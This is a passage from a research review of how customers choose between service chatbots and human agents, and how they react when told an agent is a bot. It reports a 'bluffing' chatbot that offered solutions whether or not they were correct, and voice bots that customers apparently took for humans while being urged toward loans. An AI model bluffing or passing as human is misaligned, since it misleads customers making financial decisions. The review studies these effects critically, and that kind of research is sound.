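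The difference probably comes from what the human could offer. Metrigy's respondents could imagine someone who would listen and understand, whereas the live agent in these tests was a picture beside a progress bar. The tests therefore show that people don't mind the word "chatbot" when a human would add nothing, but not that Ruth wouldn't care who hears her explain a bill. People may also choose a bot as readily as a person and still think less of it afterwards. University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes research in which customers said they were dissatisfied with bots that were as fast and efficient as humans.

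*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) traces algorithm aversion to work in which people discounted an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed humans. Other studies have found the opposite, called algorithm appreciation. In the second preliminary test, people knew that the chatbot would fail half the time but did not hold this against it any more than against a person. One might expect stronger aversion, since service bots make visible mistakes all the time.

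### How much a failed first stage costs

Kagan and colleagues also estimated how heavily participants in the labelled versions weighed each second. Participants weighed a second of service from the chatbot almost exactly as heavily as a second from the live agent (0.1709 against 0.1705 on the model's scale). But they weighed the time they spent after the chatbot had failed about 23% more heavily than the same time on the live-agent route.

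If Ruth weighed her minutes this way, the bot would have to succeed about 28% of the time to be worth trying, up from 10%. She would still start with a bot that succeeds 60% of the time, and even with the typical bot in the survey. The true threshold may be higher, because aversion grew as waits lengthened and nobody in the experiment waited ten minutes. But gatekeeper aversion of this size would not make most people refuse a fast, fairly good bot. Real customers who refuse one probably expect it to fail more often than it does, or expect failure to be more unpleasant than it was in the experiment.

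Being transferred from a failed bot to an employee is usually more unpleasant for real customers than it was for the participants, because real customers often have to explain their problem again. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of bots as gatekeepers, calls this a "cold" transfer. Customers prefer "warm" transfers, which are smoother and more personal, but bots typically can't provide them. In Parloa's survey, 10% of people said they quit an automated conversation the first time it asks them to repeat something. Wang and colleagues found at Alibaba that the results of escalation depended on the kind of failure and on how soon and how hard the employee worked on it.

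### Longer waits and a real person

Doubling all the times lowered the share of people who chose the chatbot route by an average of 4.4 percentage points. If longer waits make people more cautious, experiments that last seconds understate how reluctant someone facing a 20-minute queue would be to use a chatbot. But the time the bot could save would also grow, and an experiment whose longest route takes two or three minutes can't show which effect would be larger.

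To make the live agent more realistic, Kagan and colleagues had two research assistants play the role in a chat window. The assistants did not know what the study was testing. Following a script, they asked for the participant's "issue type", typed "Got it. Advancing you" and started the progress bar. Even this limited human contact lowered uptake of the chatbot route by seven percentage points, which suggests that experiments using only labels underestimate algorithm aversion.

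A second change had a slightly larger effect but is harder to interpret. Participants held down a button while the live agent served them and pressed separate keys for the chatbot, a difference meant to make the agent feel more continuous and human. When other people tried both actions with no mention of customer service, 31% thought holding the button felt more like a live agent and 42% more like a chatbot. The original participants may just have found one long press less annoying.

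For both changes, the researchers recruited new participants and compared them with the group from the first experiment, so the groups could have differed in other ways. Neither change made the chatbot more realistic; it was still a set of prompts and a bar. A bot that could discuss Ruth's bill might narrow the gap or make her miss a person more.

Participants who had used chatbots outside the study chose the chatbot route 13–26% more often than those who hadn't. Familiarity may make people less reluctant to use bots, or people who dislike bots may have avoided them before the study.

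### What raised uptake

When waits were long, showing the average total time for each route increased uptake of the bot the most, by up to 20 percentage points. It made little difference when waits were short. Participants could have worked out the averages from the numbers already on the screen, so some of the refusals in the long version did not reflect a considered preference for a person. Many participants had probably not done the calculation, though some may have taken the display as a hint about the right answer.

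In the first half of the survey, about two-thirds of respondents said the company had given them no estimate of how long each kind of support might take.

The standard chatbot admitted when it could not resolve a request, while a bluffing one always offered a solution, correct or not. In the short version of the experiment, the honest chatbot attracted 5–10 percentage points more participants where the chatbot was faster. In the fitted model, a failed bluff was about as annoying as two and a half extra seconds with the chatbot, but this estimate is very imprecise. With long waits, bluffing made no clear difference. Participants knew in both cases that they were dealing with a chatbot, so this comparison does not test the effect of disclosing that.

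A third remedy is to give customers a shorter wait if they tried the bot and it failed than if they went straight to the queue. Participants chose the chatbot more often when the wait after a failure was shorter. Using the estimated preferences, Kagan and colleagues calculated that making this wait 10% shorter would cut staffing costs by 11.5–14.7% at best, depending on how often the bot succeeds. All three remedies together could save up to 19.7%. No company tested this, and the abstract of *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?* does not list the remedies among the main results.

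### How long people will wait for a person

Evidence from outside this task is much weaker. Call Center Times reports a survey asking whether people with a customer service issue would wait for a live agent or try an AI assistant immediately. In March 2024, 14% said they would try the AI, rising to 37% by October. Over the same period, AI's score for solving problems in one session rose by 35 points. People may have become more willing because they expected better results, which would fit how participants in the experiments responded to success rates. But differences between the samples could also explain such a large change in seven months, and respondents had to imagine the wait for themselves.

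Parloa reports that only 5% of people will wait more than ten minutes. The figure doesn't show what the rest would do instead. They might try the bot, call back tomorrow or give up on a refund.

Records of actual use have a further problem, because companies control how long customers wait for a person. In *Why wait?*, a study of the choice between self-service machines and employees, Kokkinou and Cranage observe that waiting lines are what service operators can control most. A company that cuts its phone staff will probably see more customers use the bot, and its managers could mistake this for growing acceptance of bots. Some customers also report having had no choice. Among those who described a bot encounter to Kagan and colleagues, 73% in the first half of the survey and 61% in the second said the company had not offered them different kinds of support.

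### Choosing a bot to avoid embarrassment

In some situations, people prefer a machine even when it is no faster. In *Avoiding embarrassment online*, Jin, Walker and Reczek studied purchases that people worry will make them look bad. Mendoza College of Business, where Jin teaches, gives diarrhea medicine and acne cream as examples and says people preferred a chatbot even when shopping alone at home. According to TechChannel News' *Why consumers sometimes prefer chatbots for sensitive purchases?*, the research consisted of seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants.

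The proposed explanation is that people credit a chatbot with less of a mind than a human. *Conversations with Machines* (2021), an early presentation of the work, says that people think a chatbot is less able to feel emotions, so they feel less embarrassed in front of it and are more interested in engaging with it. This would also explain why some bank customers in the FCA's survey valued not having to discuss financial difficulties with another person. For these customers, an employee's understanding would be a drawback, even if the employee could solve the problem just as well.

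The preference may not extend to everything private. Astvansh (2025) analysed the text of a retailer's chats and found that customers preferred an employee when they wanted detailed or sensitive information. Sensitive information is not always embarrassing, and someone worried about a payment may want a person who can be held to account. Also, the retailer's customers had their own reasons for ending up with a bot or an employee, whereas Jin and colleagues ran experiments.

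Disclosure has practical value in these purchases because customers who would rather talk to a machine need to know which agents are machines. A nervous customer may treat an unlabelled chat agent as human. Reczek argues in *When consumers would prefer a chatbot over a person* (2024) that clear disclosure will become more important for companies that want customers to realise they are talking to a bot. PsyPost, reporting the same research, adds that companies should avoid making such bots too human-like. A bot called Emma with a warm manner could lose customers who would have preferred a machine.

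### Choosing a server and being told who it is

Kagan and colleagues told participants in the labelled versions which route was the chatbot before they chose. The participants' choices therefore measure how much people prefer one server to another, not how much they want to be told which one they are dealing with. The unlabelled versions don't measure that either, because participants who saw only "Channel A" and "Channel B" were not wondering whether a person was answering, and no bot was posing as one.

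Measuring how much customers value being told whether they are dealing with a machine would require a different choice. Researchers could offer two chats with the same agent, one in which the agent says at the start whether it is a machine and another in which it never says but the chat ends 30 seconds sooner. By varying the delay and counting how many people chose the slower chat, they could measure how much extra time customers would accept in order to be told, just as these experiments measure how much they would accept to avoid a transfer.

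The results suggest one reason why customers with routine problems might give up little speed or resolution to know whether they are dealing with a machine. When the success rates and times were equal, participants chose the chatbot as often as the person, so knowing which was which added nothing they needed. Ruth might likewise learn more from a notice that the agent resolves 60% of billing problems, and that customers it can't help go to the front of the queue, than from the word "AI". But this concerns only the practical use of knowing, and someone who chose the chatbot all 33 times might still object if a company passed it off as a person.

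## Online experiments on telling customers that the agent is a bot

In the choice experiments, people knew which route led to a chatbot before they picked one. In disclosure experiments, researchers give everyone the same bot and tell only some of them that it is a bot. They have run most of these studies online, with invented companies and volunteers or paid participants. Disclosure often lowered ratings and sometimes made no measurable difference, but it raised ratings after a failure.

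### The same conversation with and without a label

Participants usually read about a problem, such as a pizza that arrived cold, and then chat with a bot or read a chat that the researchers wrote in advance. A computer randomly decides who sees a label identifying the agent as a bot, and everything else in the conversation stays the same. Afterwards, everyone fills in a questionnaire, typically rating their agreement with statements about the agent or the company from one to seven.

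Customers can rate an agent lower after learning that it is a bot and still want to be told. Someone who learns that a used car has been in a crash will think less of the car but still be glad that the seller mentioned it. The experiments measure how disclosure changes people's opinion of the agent or the company, which mainly shows how much honesty hurts the company, not how much customers value it.

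### Routine and important requests

Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt, in *Trust me, I'm a bot*, tested whether the effect of disclosure depends on how much is at stake. They asked 201 people from a European online panel to imagine moving to a new flat and asking their energy provider to transfer their electricity contract. Participants then read screenshots of a chat in which an agent called Leon made the transfer. To raise the stakes, the researchers told some participants that a failed transfer would leave them paying a much higher rate to the public utility. At the end of the chat, half learned that Leon was a chatbot, and the other half read only that they could close the window.

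With low stakes, average trust in Leon was 6.33 out of seven without the label and 6.26 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With high stakes, the label lowered trust from 6.56 to 6.10. High-stakes participants who saw the label thought Leon was less competent and less concerned for their interests, even though Leon had done exactly what they wanted.

It is less certain that the stakes made the difference. If stakes didn't matter, chance would still produce a gap that large between the two drops about 8 or 9 times in 100 (p = 0.085). The warning about a higher rate also raised the perceived importance of the request only from 4.71 to 5.38 out of seven. A label might have a larger effect on a customer with an urgent problem, such as a frozen bank account.

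### Disclosure after a failure

In their second experiment, Mozafari and colleagues gave 197 new participants the low-stakes request, and for half of them Leon could not make the transfer. When Leon succeeded, the label again made no difference to trust (6.28 without it, 6.27 with it). When Leon failed, trust was higher among people who learned that Leon was a chatbot (4.06, compared with 3.55).

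These figures also allow a rough comparison between resolution and disclosure. Without a label, failing to solve the problem lowered trust in Leon by 2.73 points. After a failure, the label raised trust by 0.51 points, about a fifth of that loss. Customers who learned after a failure that Leon was a bot still trusted it far less than customers whose problem was solved and who were not told.

Mozafari and colleagues attribute the improvement to how people look for causes when something goes wrong. Suppose Leon works for the phone company and tells Ruth three times that it can't find the second charge on her bill. If she thinks Leon may be an employee, she may conclude that he can't be bothered to look. Learning that Leon is a program gives her a less insulting explanation, which the researchers compare to an apology. The parts of the trust score fit this account. After a failure, the label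 left ratings of Leon's competence nearly unchanged (3.13 and 3.12) but raised ratings of its integrity from 3.77 to 4.58 and of its goodwill from 3.58 to 4.39.

After a success, the customer has no failure to explain, so telling them that the agent is a bot does little except remind them of any doubts they have about bots. Those doubts may not matter much for a simple change of address, but they matter more when a mistake would be expensive, as with a transfer, because the customer has to trust that it went through.

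The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Disclosure did not change how far participants held the agent responsible for the failure, but they could only place responsibility between themselves and the agent, so their answers don't show whether they blamed a lazy employee or a limited program. The contrast between success and failure could also be due to chance (p = 0.104). And because the disclosure always came last, the experiment doesn't show that disclosure at the start of a chat would soften reactions to a later failure.

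Mozafari and colleagues suggest that companies program a bot to disclose that it is a bot once it can't solve a problem. If a company disclosed only then, customers whose problems the bot solved would not be told they had dealt with a machine. This would also break the law where disclosure is required in every case.

### A label that few people remembered

Reading a finished chat is a poor substitute for taking part in one. In *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots*, van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal (2024) had 194 people, most of them Americans, chat with a working bot about a pizza that was late, cold and the wrong one. The bot apologised and offered a full refund. It introduced itself to half of the participants as "Sara from Yummy to Eat" and to the others as "Sara, a chatbot from Yummy to Eat".

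The label had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. Participants in both groups found Sara about equally human-like, and their sense of dealing with another social being was nearly the same (5.79 without the label, 5.83 with it). The study did not measure trust or willingness to buy, so it doesn't directly contradict the drop that Mozafari and colleagues found.

Many participants seem to have missed the label. Only 24% of those shown it could pick out the introduction that contained the word "chatbot", while 55% chose the version without it. A company could satisfy a disclosure rule with a label like this without informing most of its customers.

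### Labels before and during the chat

Disclosure had a clearer effect in *Should a Chatbot Disclose Itself?* (2021). De Cicco, Silva and Palumbo used Facebook to recruit 160 Italians, whose average age was 22, to order food from a fictional retailer's bot. Half first read that an artificial agent provided the service, and the bot then introduced itself to them as a chatbot. Their average trust in the retailer was 4.82 out of seven, compared with 5.26 in the group that wasn't told. Their general attitude towards the retailer was also one point lower.

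*The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, also on ordering food. The first appears to use the same data as the 2021 paper, since the number of participants, their average age, the share of women and the trust scores all match or nearly match. It should therefore not count as a replication of the 2021 result.

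The later paper adds a measure of how likely participants were to buy from the retailer, which was 5.17 without the label and 5.06 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its abstract nevertheless says that the decline in trust "negatively influences" purchase intention. That claim rests on a statistical model in which the label lowers trust and people with less trust are less willing to buy. This indirect effect can appear in the model even though, overall, people who saw the label were about as willing to buy as those who didn't.

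In the second experiment, with 231 people, labeling the agent as a bot lowered trust from 5.35 to 4.23 when the bot was plain, but had no clear effect when it was sociable and used emojis and the customer's name.

The third experiment, with 214 people, compared two ways of disclosing the bot with saying nothing:

| Disclosure | Trust in the retailer | Likelihood of buying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 5.32 |
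| On a page before the chat | 5.25 | 5.42 |
| During the chat | 3.82 | 3.94 |

The drop of more than 1.4 points is the largest effect of disclosure on trust in any of these online experiments. De Cicco and colleagues attribute it to timing, because they think a reminder in the middle of a conversation interrupts it and brings out what they call speciesism, a belief that humans are superior to machines. The drop was concentrated among people who scored high on the researchers' own speciesism scale. But the scale includes statements such as "I prefer interacting with humans rather than non-human agents", so the result is partly that people who dislike dealing with bots reacted badly to being reminded that they were talking to one.

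The two labels differed in wording as well as timing. The page before the chat contained one neutral sentence about a chatbot supported by artificial intelligence. During the chat, the bot called itself "a programmed textbot" and thanked customers for ordering with "the chatbot Pizzabot". This wording may have reduced some participants' confidence in the retailer regardless of when it appeared. In the first experiment, the bot's simpler statement "I am a chatbot" lowered trust by less than half a point.

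If the result for the early notice holds up, it is good news for both customers and companies. A notice before the chat is the most useful kind for someone like Ruth, because she can act on it from the start, and in this experiment it did not hurt the retailer.

De Cicco and colleagues also excluded participants who answered incorrectly when asked whether they had seen a disclosure, so their results describe people who noticed the label. Van der Goot and colleagues kept everyone, including the many who could not recall it. That difference alone could explain much of the disagreement between the two research teams.

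### Explanations for lower ratings

One explanation is that people expect a bot to know less and care less than an employee. Van der Goot and colleagues draw this explanation from a field experiment on voice bots, in which customers saw disclosed bots as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, and purchases fell by 79.7%. Mozafari and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment that involved no sale. In their high-stakes condition, the label lowered Leon's competence rating from 6.75 to 6.16 and its goodwill rating from 6.69 to 6.36. The effect on its integrity rating was smaller and could be due to chance, so there is little sign that participants felt Leon had tricked them.

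Both Mozafari and colleagues and De Cicco and colleagues describe trust as the link between disclosure and losing customers. Mozafari and colleagues measured trust by asking about competence, integrity and goodwill, so it is hardly a separate explanation. Participants also answered the questions about trust and about staying with the company in the same questionnaire. Someone in a generous mood would rate both highly, so the correlation between them can't show that lower trust would make a real customer leave.

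Disclosure could also help a bot by lowering expectations, which the bot can then exceed. In *Humanizing chatbots*, Go and Sundar (2019) asked 141 people to discuss buying a digital camera with an online agent labelled as either a human or a chatbot. The human label led people to expect more interactivity, meaning replies that respond closely to what the customer just said. According to Technology Networks' *Chatbots need more chat before they become human-like*, a human was answering in every condition, so participants who saw the chatbot label were misinformed. Still, the design shows that the label alone can change what people expect.

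Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021) found in *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* that human-like bots lowered angry customers' satisfaction by raising unrealistic expectations. Similarly, an interviewee who tried both versions of Sara was more impressed with it after learning it was a bot.

But there is little evidence that customers give a bot extra credit for doing well. If they did, trust in Leon should have risen when participants learned that a chatbot had solved the problem. Instead, it stayed the same for routine requests and fell for important ones. Lower expectations seem to limit disappointment more than they earn praise. Companies may also be able to adjust these expectations directly. Van der Goot and colleagues describe a further experiment by Mozafari's group in which labeling the chatbot lowered trust, but less so when the label came with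 information about the chatbot's expertise or weaknesses.

### The suspicion of cost-cutting

Customers may also object to a bot because of what they infer about the company. Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* that people rated identical service lower when a bot provided it, because they believed the company was cutting costs at their expense. If Ruth thinks the phone company replaced its staff to save money, she may resent the bot even if it gives her a refund.

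*Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate* (Boegershausen, Castelo and colleagues, 2023) describes six experiments. In one, a humanoid robot took orders in a Dutch coffee shop. In others, people dealt online with hotel booking agents or phone companies. The University of Alberta reports that the researchers told some participants that their chatbot was human, and that people who thought they had a bot gave lower ratings whether or not they were right. This is strong evidence that the belief itself matters, since the quality of the service can't explain the difference.

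The penalty was modest. Science Says' *How to get people to like your chatbot*, a newsletter summary of the research, puts it at about 8.5% in an online experiment where people learned that a bot had served them. Castelo and colleagues found two ways to remove it:

- **Sharing the savings.** When customers of the bot got a 20% discount, their ratings came within 0.4% of those that other customers gave a human at full price, by Science Says' account.
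- **Clearly better service.** A bot that was much faster than the human and still answered every question got higher ratings than the human did.

Both results fit the cost-cutting explanation, because a discount or a faster answer gives the customer a share of the benefit. But neither proves it, because people like discounts and fast answers whoever serves them, so either could have made up for a simple dislike of machines. Participants' own accounts are better evidence. Those who rated bots lower most often did so because they were convinced that automation is meant to benefit the company.

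The result for the faster bot matters more to the question of what customers value most, because these customers rated a bot above a person once it saved them enough time. This suggests that speed and resolution can outweigh a dislike of being served by a machine. Wharton (2025), in guidance produced with Science Says, similarly reports that evaluations rose by 37.2% when companies drew attention to a chatbot's superior performance. A notice that reads "I'm a bot, I answer at once and I can refund you" might therefore do a company less harm than the word "bot" alone.

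### What unlabelled participants believed

A label can't tell people something they already know. If everyone in the unlabelled group has guessed that the agent is a bot, both groups hold the same belief, and the experiment no longer compares customers who know with customers who don't. The studies differ widely in how they checked this:

| Study | What participants without a bot label believed | Main effect of the label |
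|---|---|---|
| Mozafari and colleagues, stakes | Average of 3.02, where 1 means a chatbot and 7 a human | Less trust when stakes were high |
| Mozafari and colleagues, failure | Average of 2.68 on the same scale | More trust after a failure |
| Van der Goot and colleagues | 67% said non-human, 26.6% human | None that was significant |
| De Cicco and colleagues, 2021 | 93.8% across both groups said they knew the retailer was artificial | Less trust |
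| De Cicco and colleagues, 2025, second and third experiments | The check asked only whether they had noticed a disclosure | Less trust, except with a sociable bot or an early notice |
| Go and Sundar | The agent's label said it was human | Lower expectations than with the human label |

Van der Goot and colleagues' figures show how this can produce a null result. The label reduced the share of participants who thought they had talked to a human from 26.6% to 14%, so it corrected the belief of about one person in eight. If learning the truth lowered a person's rating by a full point, the group's average would fall by only about 0.13 points. Ratings of Sara's social presence typically varied by about a point from person to person, and with at most 100 people in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

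Sara was easy to recognise as a bot. In interviews before the experiment, seven of eight people were fairly sure that the unlabelled version was not human, citing its instant replies, requests to rephrase and flawless grammar. Participants in an online study also have more reason to suspect a bot than Ruth would have on her phone company's website, because they are chatting inside a questionnaire. Asking them after the chat who had been answering may also have made some of them suspicious. Even so, a fifth of all participants said they had talked to a human.

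Beliefs can't explain every result. In the experiment on failure, the label moved the average belief about Leon by only about half a point, from 2.68 to 2.14, yet it raised trust by about as much. Participants who already suspected a bot may have given the company credit for admitting it, which would fit the higher ratings for integrity. This suggests that customers can value candour even when they learn little from it.

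The 2021 experiment by De Cicco and colleagues is harder to interpret. If nearly everyone knew that the retailer was artificial, the label must have worked as a reminder. But the 2025 paper, which apparently describes the same participants, reports that 94% knew the food delivery service was *fictitious*, not artificial. If that version is right, the researchers never established what the unlabelled group believed about the agent. Either way, most participants could probably tell that they were using a program, because they ordered by clicking buttons in a menu.

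Castelo and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by telling some participants that a human was serving them. This makes beliefs differ more sharply between groups, but the comparison is slightly different from the one a company faces when deciding whether to label its bot. The company has to compare labeling the bot with saying nothing, and the effect of the label will depend on how many customers would otherwise have thought the bot was human.

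### Bots built on language models

Most of these experiments used bots that are now out of date. Van der Goot and colleagues ran theirs in June 2021, and Mozafari and colleagues submitted their paper in 2020. De Cicco and colleagues published in April 2025, but they first submitted their paper in January 2022, and their bot followed fixed rules. Participants who doubted what a bot could do were often right about the bots of the time.

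Language models could change the effect of disclosure in two ways. Customers who know that current bots can issue a refund or rebook a flight may not think less of an agent because it is a bot. But more customers mistake fluent bots for people, so a label will surprise more of them than it did when bots kept asking customers to rephrase. The older null results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a company labelled a bot that most of its customers had taken for an employee.

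In *When customers know it's AI* (2025), Hao, Zhang and Demir studied messages that a language model wrote to food delivery customers after something had gone wrong. They varied how emotional the situation was and whether people knew that AI had written the message. They concluded that people found the simulated empathy inauthentic, and that those more familiar with generative AI were more critical. Kagan and colleagues had found that people with experience of chatbots were more willing to choose one. Familiarity may make customers more willing to use a bot for a refund but also more critical of its expressions of sympathy.

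*Chatbots in Disguise*, another study of food delivery complaints, reports two laboratory experiments in which participants dealt with a chatbot, an agent based on ChatGPT, a human, or an agent whose identity they did not know. Satisfaction fell only in the last group, whose members also behaved strategically, adapting what they did to get a better outcome. They had not been told they were dealing with a bot, so prejudice against bots can't easily explain why they alone were less satisfied. A company that hides its bot to avoid that prejudice may leave customers wondering who is answering, which they may like even less than being told it is a bot.

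## Field experiments on disclosure in real business calls and chats

In a field experiment, a company varies what it tells its own customers or contractors, who can hang up and who, unlike participants in online experiments, have money or time at stake. In one trial, telling customers that the caller was a machine cut sales of a loan by about 80%. In another, a similar notice made truck drivers less likely to respond, but about as many were willing to take a load as without the notice.

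### A loan offer by telephone

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, ran the trial that found the 79.7% fall in purchases van der Goot and colleagues cite. An online finance company in Asia made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, using employees for some and a voice bot for others. According to Leeuwis, in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, the customers had good credit and had paid 11 of the 12 monthly instalments on a loan, and the caller invited them to renew it on special terms available for 24 hours. The company had trained the bot on recordings from its call centre and given it a woman's voice. Leeuwis reports that 97% of customers did not notice it was a machine.

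The company assigned customers at random to six groups. The table sets the sales of the bot that never disclosed at 100:

| Caller | When customers learned it was a bot | Relative sales |
|---|---|---|
| The company's best sellers | (Human caller) | About 100 |
| The company's weakest sellers | (Human caller) | 20–25 |
| Bot | Never | 100 |
| Bot | At the start of the call | About 20 |
| Bot | At the end of the conversation | Lower than after the decision |
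| Bot | After deciding about the loan | Close to the best sellers |

The 79.7% fall is therefore relative, not a drop in percentage points. Luo and colleagues call the weaker human group "inexperienced", but Leeuwis reports that the company chose its members because their sales over the previous six months were in the bottom fifth. The bot outsold these poor sellers, who were not necessarily new, by about four to one.

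More than 56% of customers hung up after the early notice, which explains much of the lost sales but not all. If 44 customers in 100 stayed on the line and sales still fell to a fifth, those who stayed bought less than half as often as customers who heard no notice. Those who stayed were probably also more interested, so the notice seems to have put off many people who were willing to listen. Luo and colleagues attribute this to customers' lower opinion of a bot's knowledge and empathy, which also appeared online, and describe customers as curt once they knew they were talking to a bot.

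Luo and colleagues write that disclosure reduced purchases less among customers who already used AI apps. Leeuwis goes further and reports that an early notice raised purchases in this group. The company could not assign experience with AI apps at random, and people who use them may also be younger or more comfortable borrowing online.

### Early and late disclosure

Leeuwis advises companies to reveal the bot only after the customer has decided, because they lose few sales that way. Late disclosure protects sales by withholding the information until the customer has little use for it, since it can then change the outcome only if the customer reverses the decision.

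The customers who learned at the end of the conversation that the caller was a machine are more revealing, because they had heard the whole pitch and could judge how well the caller knew the loan. *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the publisher, INFORMS, distinguishes them from customers who learned after buying, so they had apparently not yet decided. They still bought less than customers who learned after deciding, so a good conversation did not fully remove the effect of the disclosure.

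These results seem to contradict De Cicco and colleagues, who found that a notice before a chat did no harm but a reminder during it did a great deal of harm. But their participants had signed up for a study about ordering food, so they had a reason to continue whatever the notice said. People who answer an unexpected sales call have no such reason, and a notice in the first sentence gives them an easy chance to hang up. The best time for a company to disclose probably depends on whether the customer wanted the conversation.

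### Offering loads to truck drivers

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied calls that a voice bot made for YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with goods to carry. The bot called 11,000 drivers, asked whether each still worked a certain route, offered a load, and promised that someone would call back about the price.

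Both bots introduced themselves as the platform's dispatcher, but the disclosed one first said it was an AI customer service agent. The Chinese term it used for this literally means "intelligent customer service", which may have left some drivers unsure what was calling them.

Other versions of the bot sounded more human. Some used interjections such as "well" and "mm-hmm", some used fillers such as "so, um", and some used both. The online appendix to the paper by Xu and colleagues gives estimates for each version, from which these approximate shares follow:

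| Version of the bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers willing to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, undisclosed | 85% | 35% |
| Plain, disclosed | 74% | 36% |
| Interjections, undisclosed | 91% | 46% |
| Fillers, undisclosed | 92% | 55% |
| Both, undisclosed | 92% | 49% |
| Both, disclosed | 87% | 50% |

Xu and colleagues summarise the effect of disclosure as "around 11%", but the response rate fell by 11 percentage points, or about 13% of its original level. They also mix scales in crediting human-like speech with gains of over 5.6% in responses, 24.9% in conversation length and 10.1% in willingness to accept. The figure for length can only be relative, while the other two are in percentage points and are the smallest gains among the undisclosed versions. Since 35% of drivers were willing to begin with, a gain of ten points is a relative increase of more than a quarter.

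Fewer drivers responded when the bot disclosed that it was a machine, but the share of all called drivers who were willing to take the load rose by less than one point, a change that could easily be due to chance. The drivers who dropped out may mostly have been ones who would have turned the load down anyway. The disclosure may also have driven away some willing drivers and made others more willing, but the two effects would have had to cancel out by coincidence.

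*Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an account from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, says that human-like speech had a similar benefit with or without disclosure, which is true of willingness but not of responses. With the human-like bot, disclosure still lowered the response rate by about 5.5 points, half as much as with the plain one. A company that switched from the plain, undisclosed bot to the human-like, disclosed one would have kept roughly the same response rate.

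Xu and colleagues suggest that the hesitations made drivers trust the bot more, citing the fact that drivers gave more information to the versions that used fillers. But drivers who talk longer have more chances to mention where the truck is, so this doesn't show that trust was the cause. Fillers may also have made the bot easier to follow on a noisy road, or convinced more drivers in the undisclosed groups that they were talking to a person. That last explanation can't fully account for the 15-point rise in willingness in the disclosed group, because the bot had told those drivers what it was.

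The platform then adopted the human-like speech. Among 572 drivers whom the bot had called both before and after the change, responses rose by about seven points and willingness by twelve. There was no control group, so part of the increase could reflect a busier season.

### Why one loss was so much larger

Disclosure reduced purchases by 80% in relative terms in the lending trial and reduced responses by 11 percentage points in the freight trial. The freight outcome closest to a purchase is willingness to take the load, which did not clearly change. The estimate makes a fall of more than about 2.5 points, or 7% of the original share, unlikely. The gap between the trials is therefore wider for the final decision than a comparison of 80 with 11 would suggest.

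The caller's request probably explains much of the difference between the loan and freight results. Renewing a loan commits the customer to months of repayments, whereas a driver who shows interest in a load can still refuse when a person calls back about the price. UNC Kenan-Flagler writes that drivers accepted more orders, but the trial measured only what they said on the phone. Some might have dropped out later for reasons unrelated to the bot.

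The drivers and the borrowers also had different things to gain. The drivers had registered with the platform to get offers of loads, and a driver with an empty truck earns nothing until he finds one. The borrowers had nearly paid off their debt, and nothing suggests that they had asked for another loan. Choi, Huang and colleagues, who studied debt collection calls, describe the renewal offer as attractive, but even an attractive loan is easier to pass up than a day's work, and borrowers who wanted one could have looked elsewhere.

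The design of the calls matters too. The sales bot had a convincing human voice, so almost everyone who heard the notice learned from it that they were talking to a machine. Drivers may have recognised the plain freight bot more easily, in which case fewer of them learned anything from the notice. The freight bot also moved straight on to the route and the load, which gave drivers a practical question to answer. The loan bot's script pressed for a decision within a day, and people may be warier of a machine when it hurries them.

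The trials took place in different industries, with different people and voices, so they can't show how much each difference contributed. A company could find out by having one bot make both kinds of offer, such as a loan and a free appointment, to the same customers and disclose that it is a bot in a random half of the calls.

### Prejudice or a material fact

Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to "a subjective human perception against machines", since the bot was objectively competent. INFORMS calls this reaction customer pushback. In a 2020 interview with the Fox School of Business, where he teaches, Luo cites films such as *The Terminator* as a sign that people have always been wary of robots. On this reading, the loan was the same whoever offered it, so a customer who hung up but would have benefited from it missed a good deal, and the company lost a sale. Luo adds that bots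 save on labour, which could make the product cheaper.

The main evidence for this reading is that the undisclosed bot sold about as much as the best employees. Customers who didn't know it was a bot evidently found nothing wrong with it. But sales measure how well a caller persuades customers, not how well it serves them. The bot may have explained the loan more clearly than weak sellers did, or it may only have been better at getting people to agree. If the 24-hour deadline was pushing some customers into debt they didn't need, telling them about the bot helped them.

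The other reading is that the caller's identity was a material fact, one that would matter to a reasonable person making the decision. Roughly four out of five customers who agreed to the loan with the undisclosed bot would not have done so if it had said at the start that it was a bot, so they agreed partly because the company withheld that fact. On this reading, the company could get those sales only by keeping customers uninformed, so losing them should not count against disclosure.

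Customers could have sensible reasons to care whether they are dealing with a machine. An employee might notice that a loan doesn't suit someone, and can later answer for a promise made on the phone. Many people also find it harder to refuse a person. *Better than Human?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this at a Chinese lender that used both employees and voice bots to call people with overdue payments. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to a bot with a recognisably synthetic voice. These borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds than those called by an employee, but 21% fewer promised to pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word.

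The bots in that trial also handled complicated conversations badly, so a weaker sense of obligation explains only part of the difference. Still, sounding human may help an undisclosed sales bot. Customers who think they are talking to a friendly employee may stay on the line out of politeness, and agree partly to avoid disappointing her. Luo's customers became curt when they learned they were talking to a bot. If politeness produced some of the undisclosed bot's sales, those sales depended on customers' false belief that they were talking to a person.

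A large change in behaviour does not show that a fact is material, though. *Two-sided Impacts of Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms*, from the Fox School of Business, describes two field experiments by Jaehwuen Jung on a complaints platform. Customers were more satisfied when they could see which employee was helping them, but they also preferred employees from the ethnic majority. Few people would conclude that companies owe customers information about an employee's ethnicity so that they can act on it. To call a fact material, one has to show that customers have a good reason to use it. The fall in sales does not show this, nor does it show that customers' reaction made them worse off, which one would have to show to call it a prejudice.

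### Data that would separate the two readings

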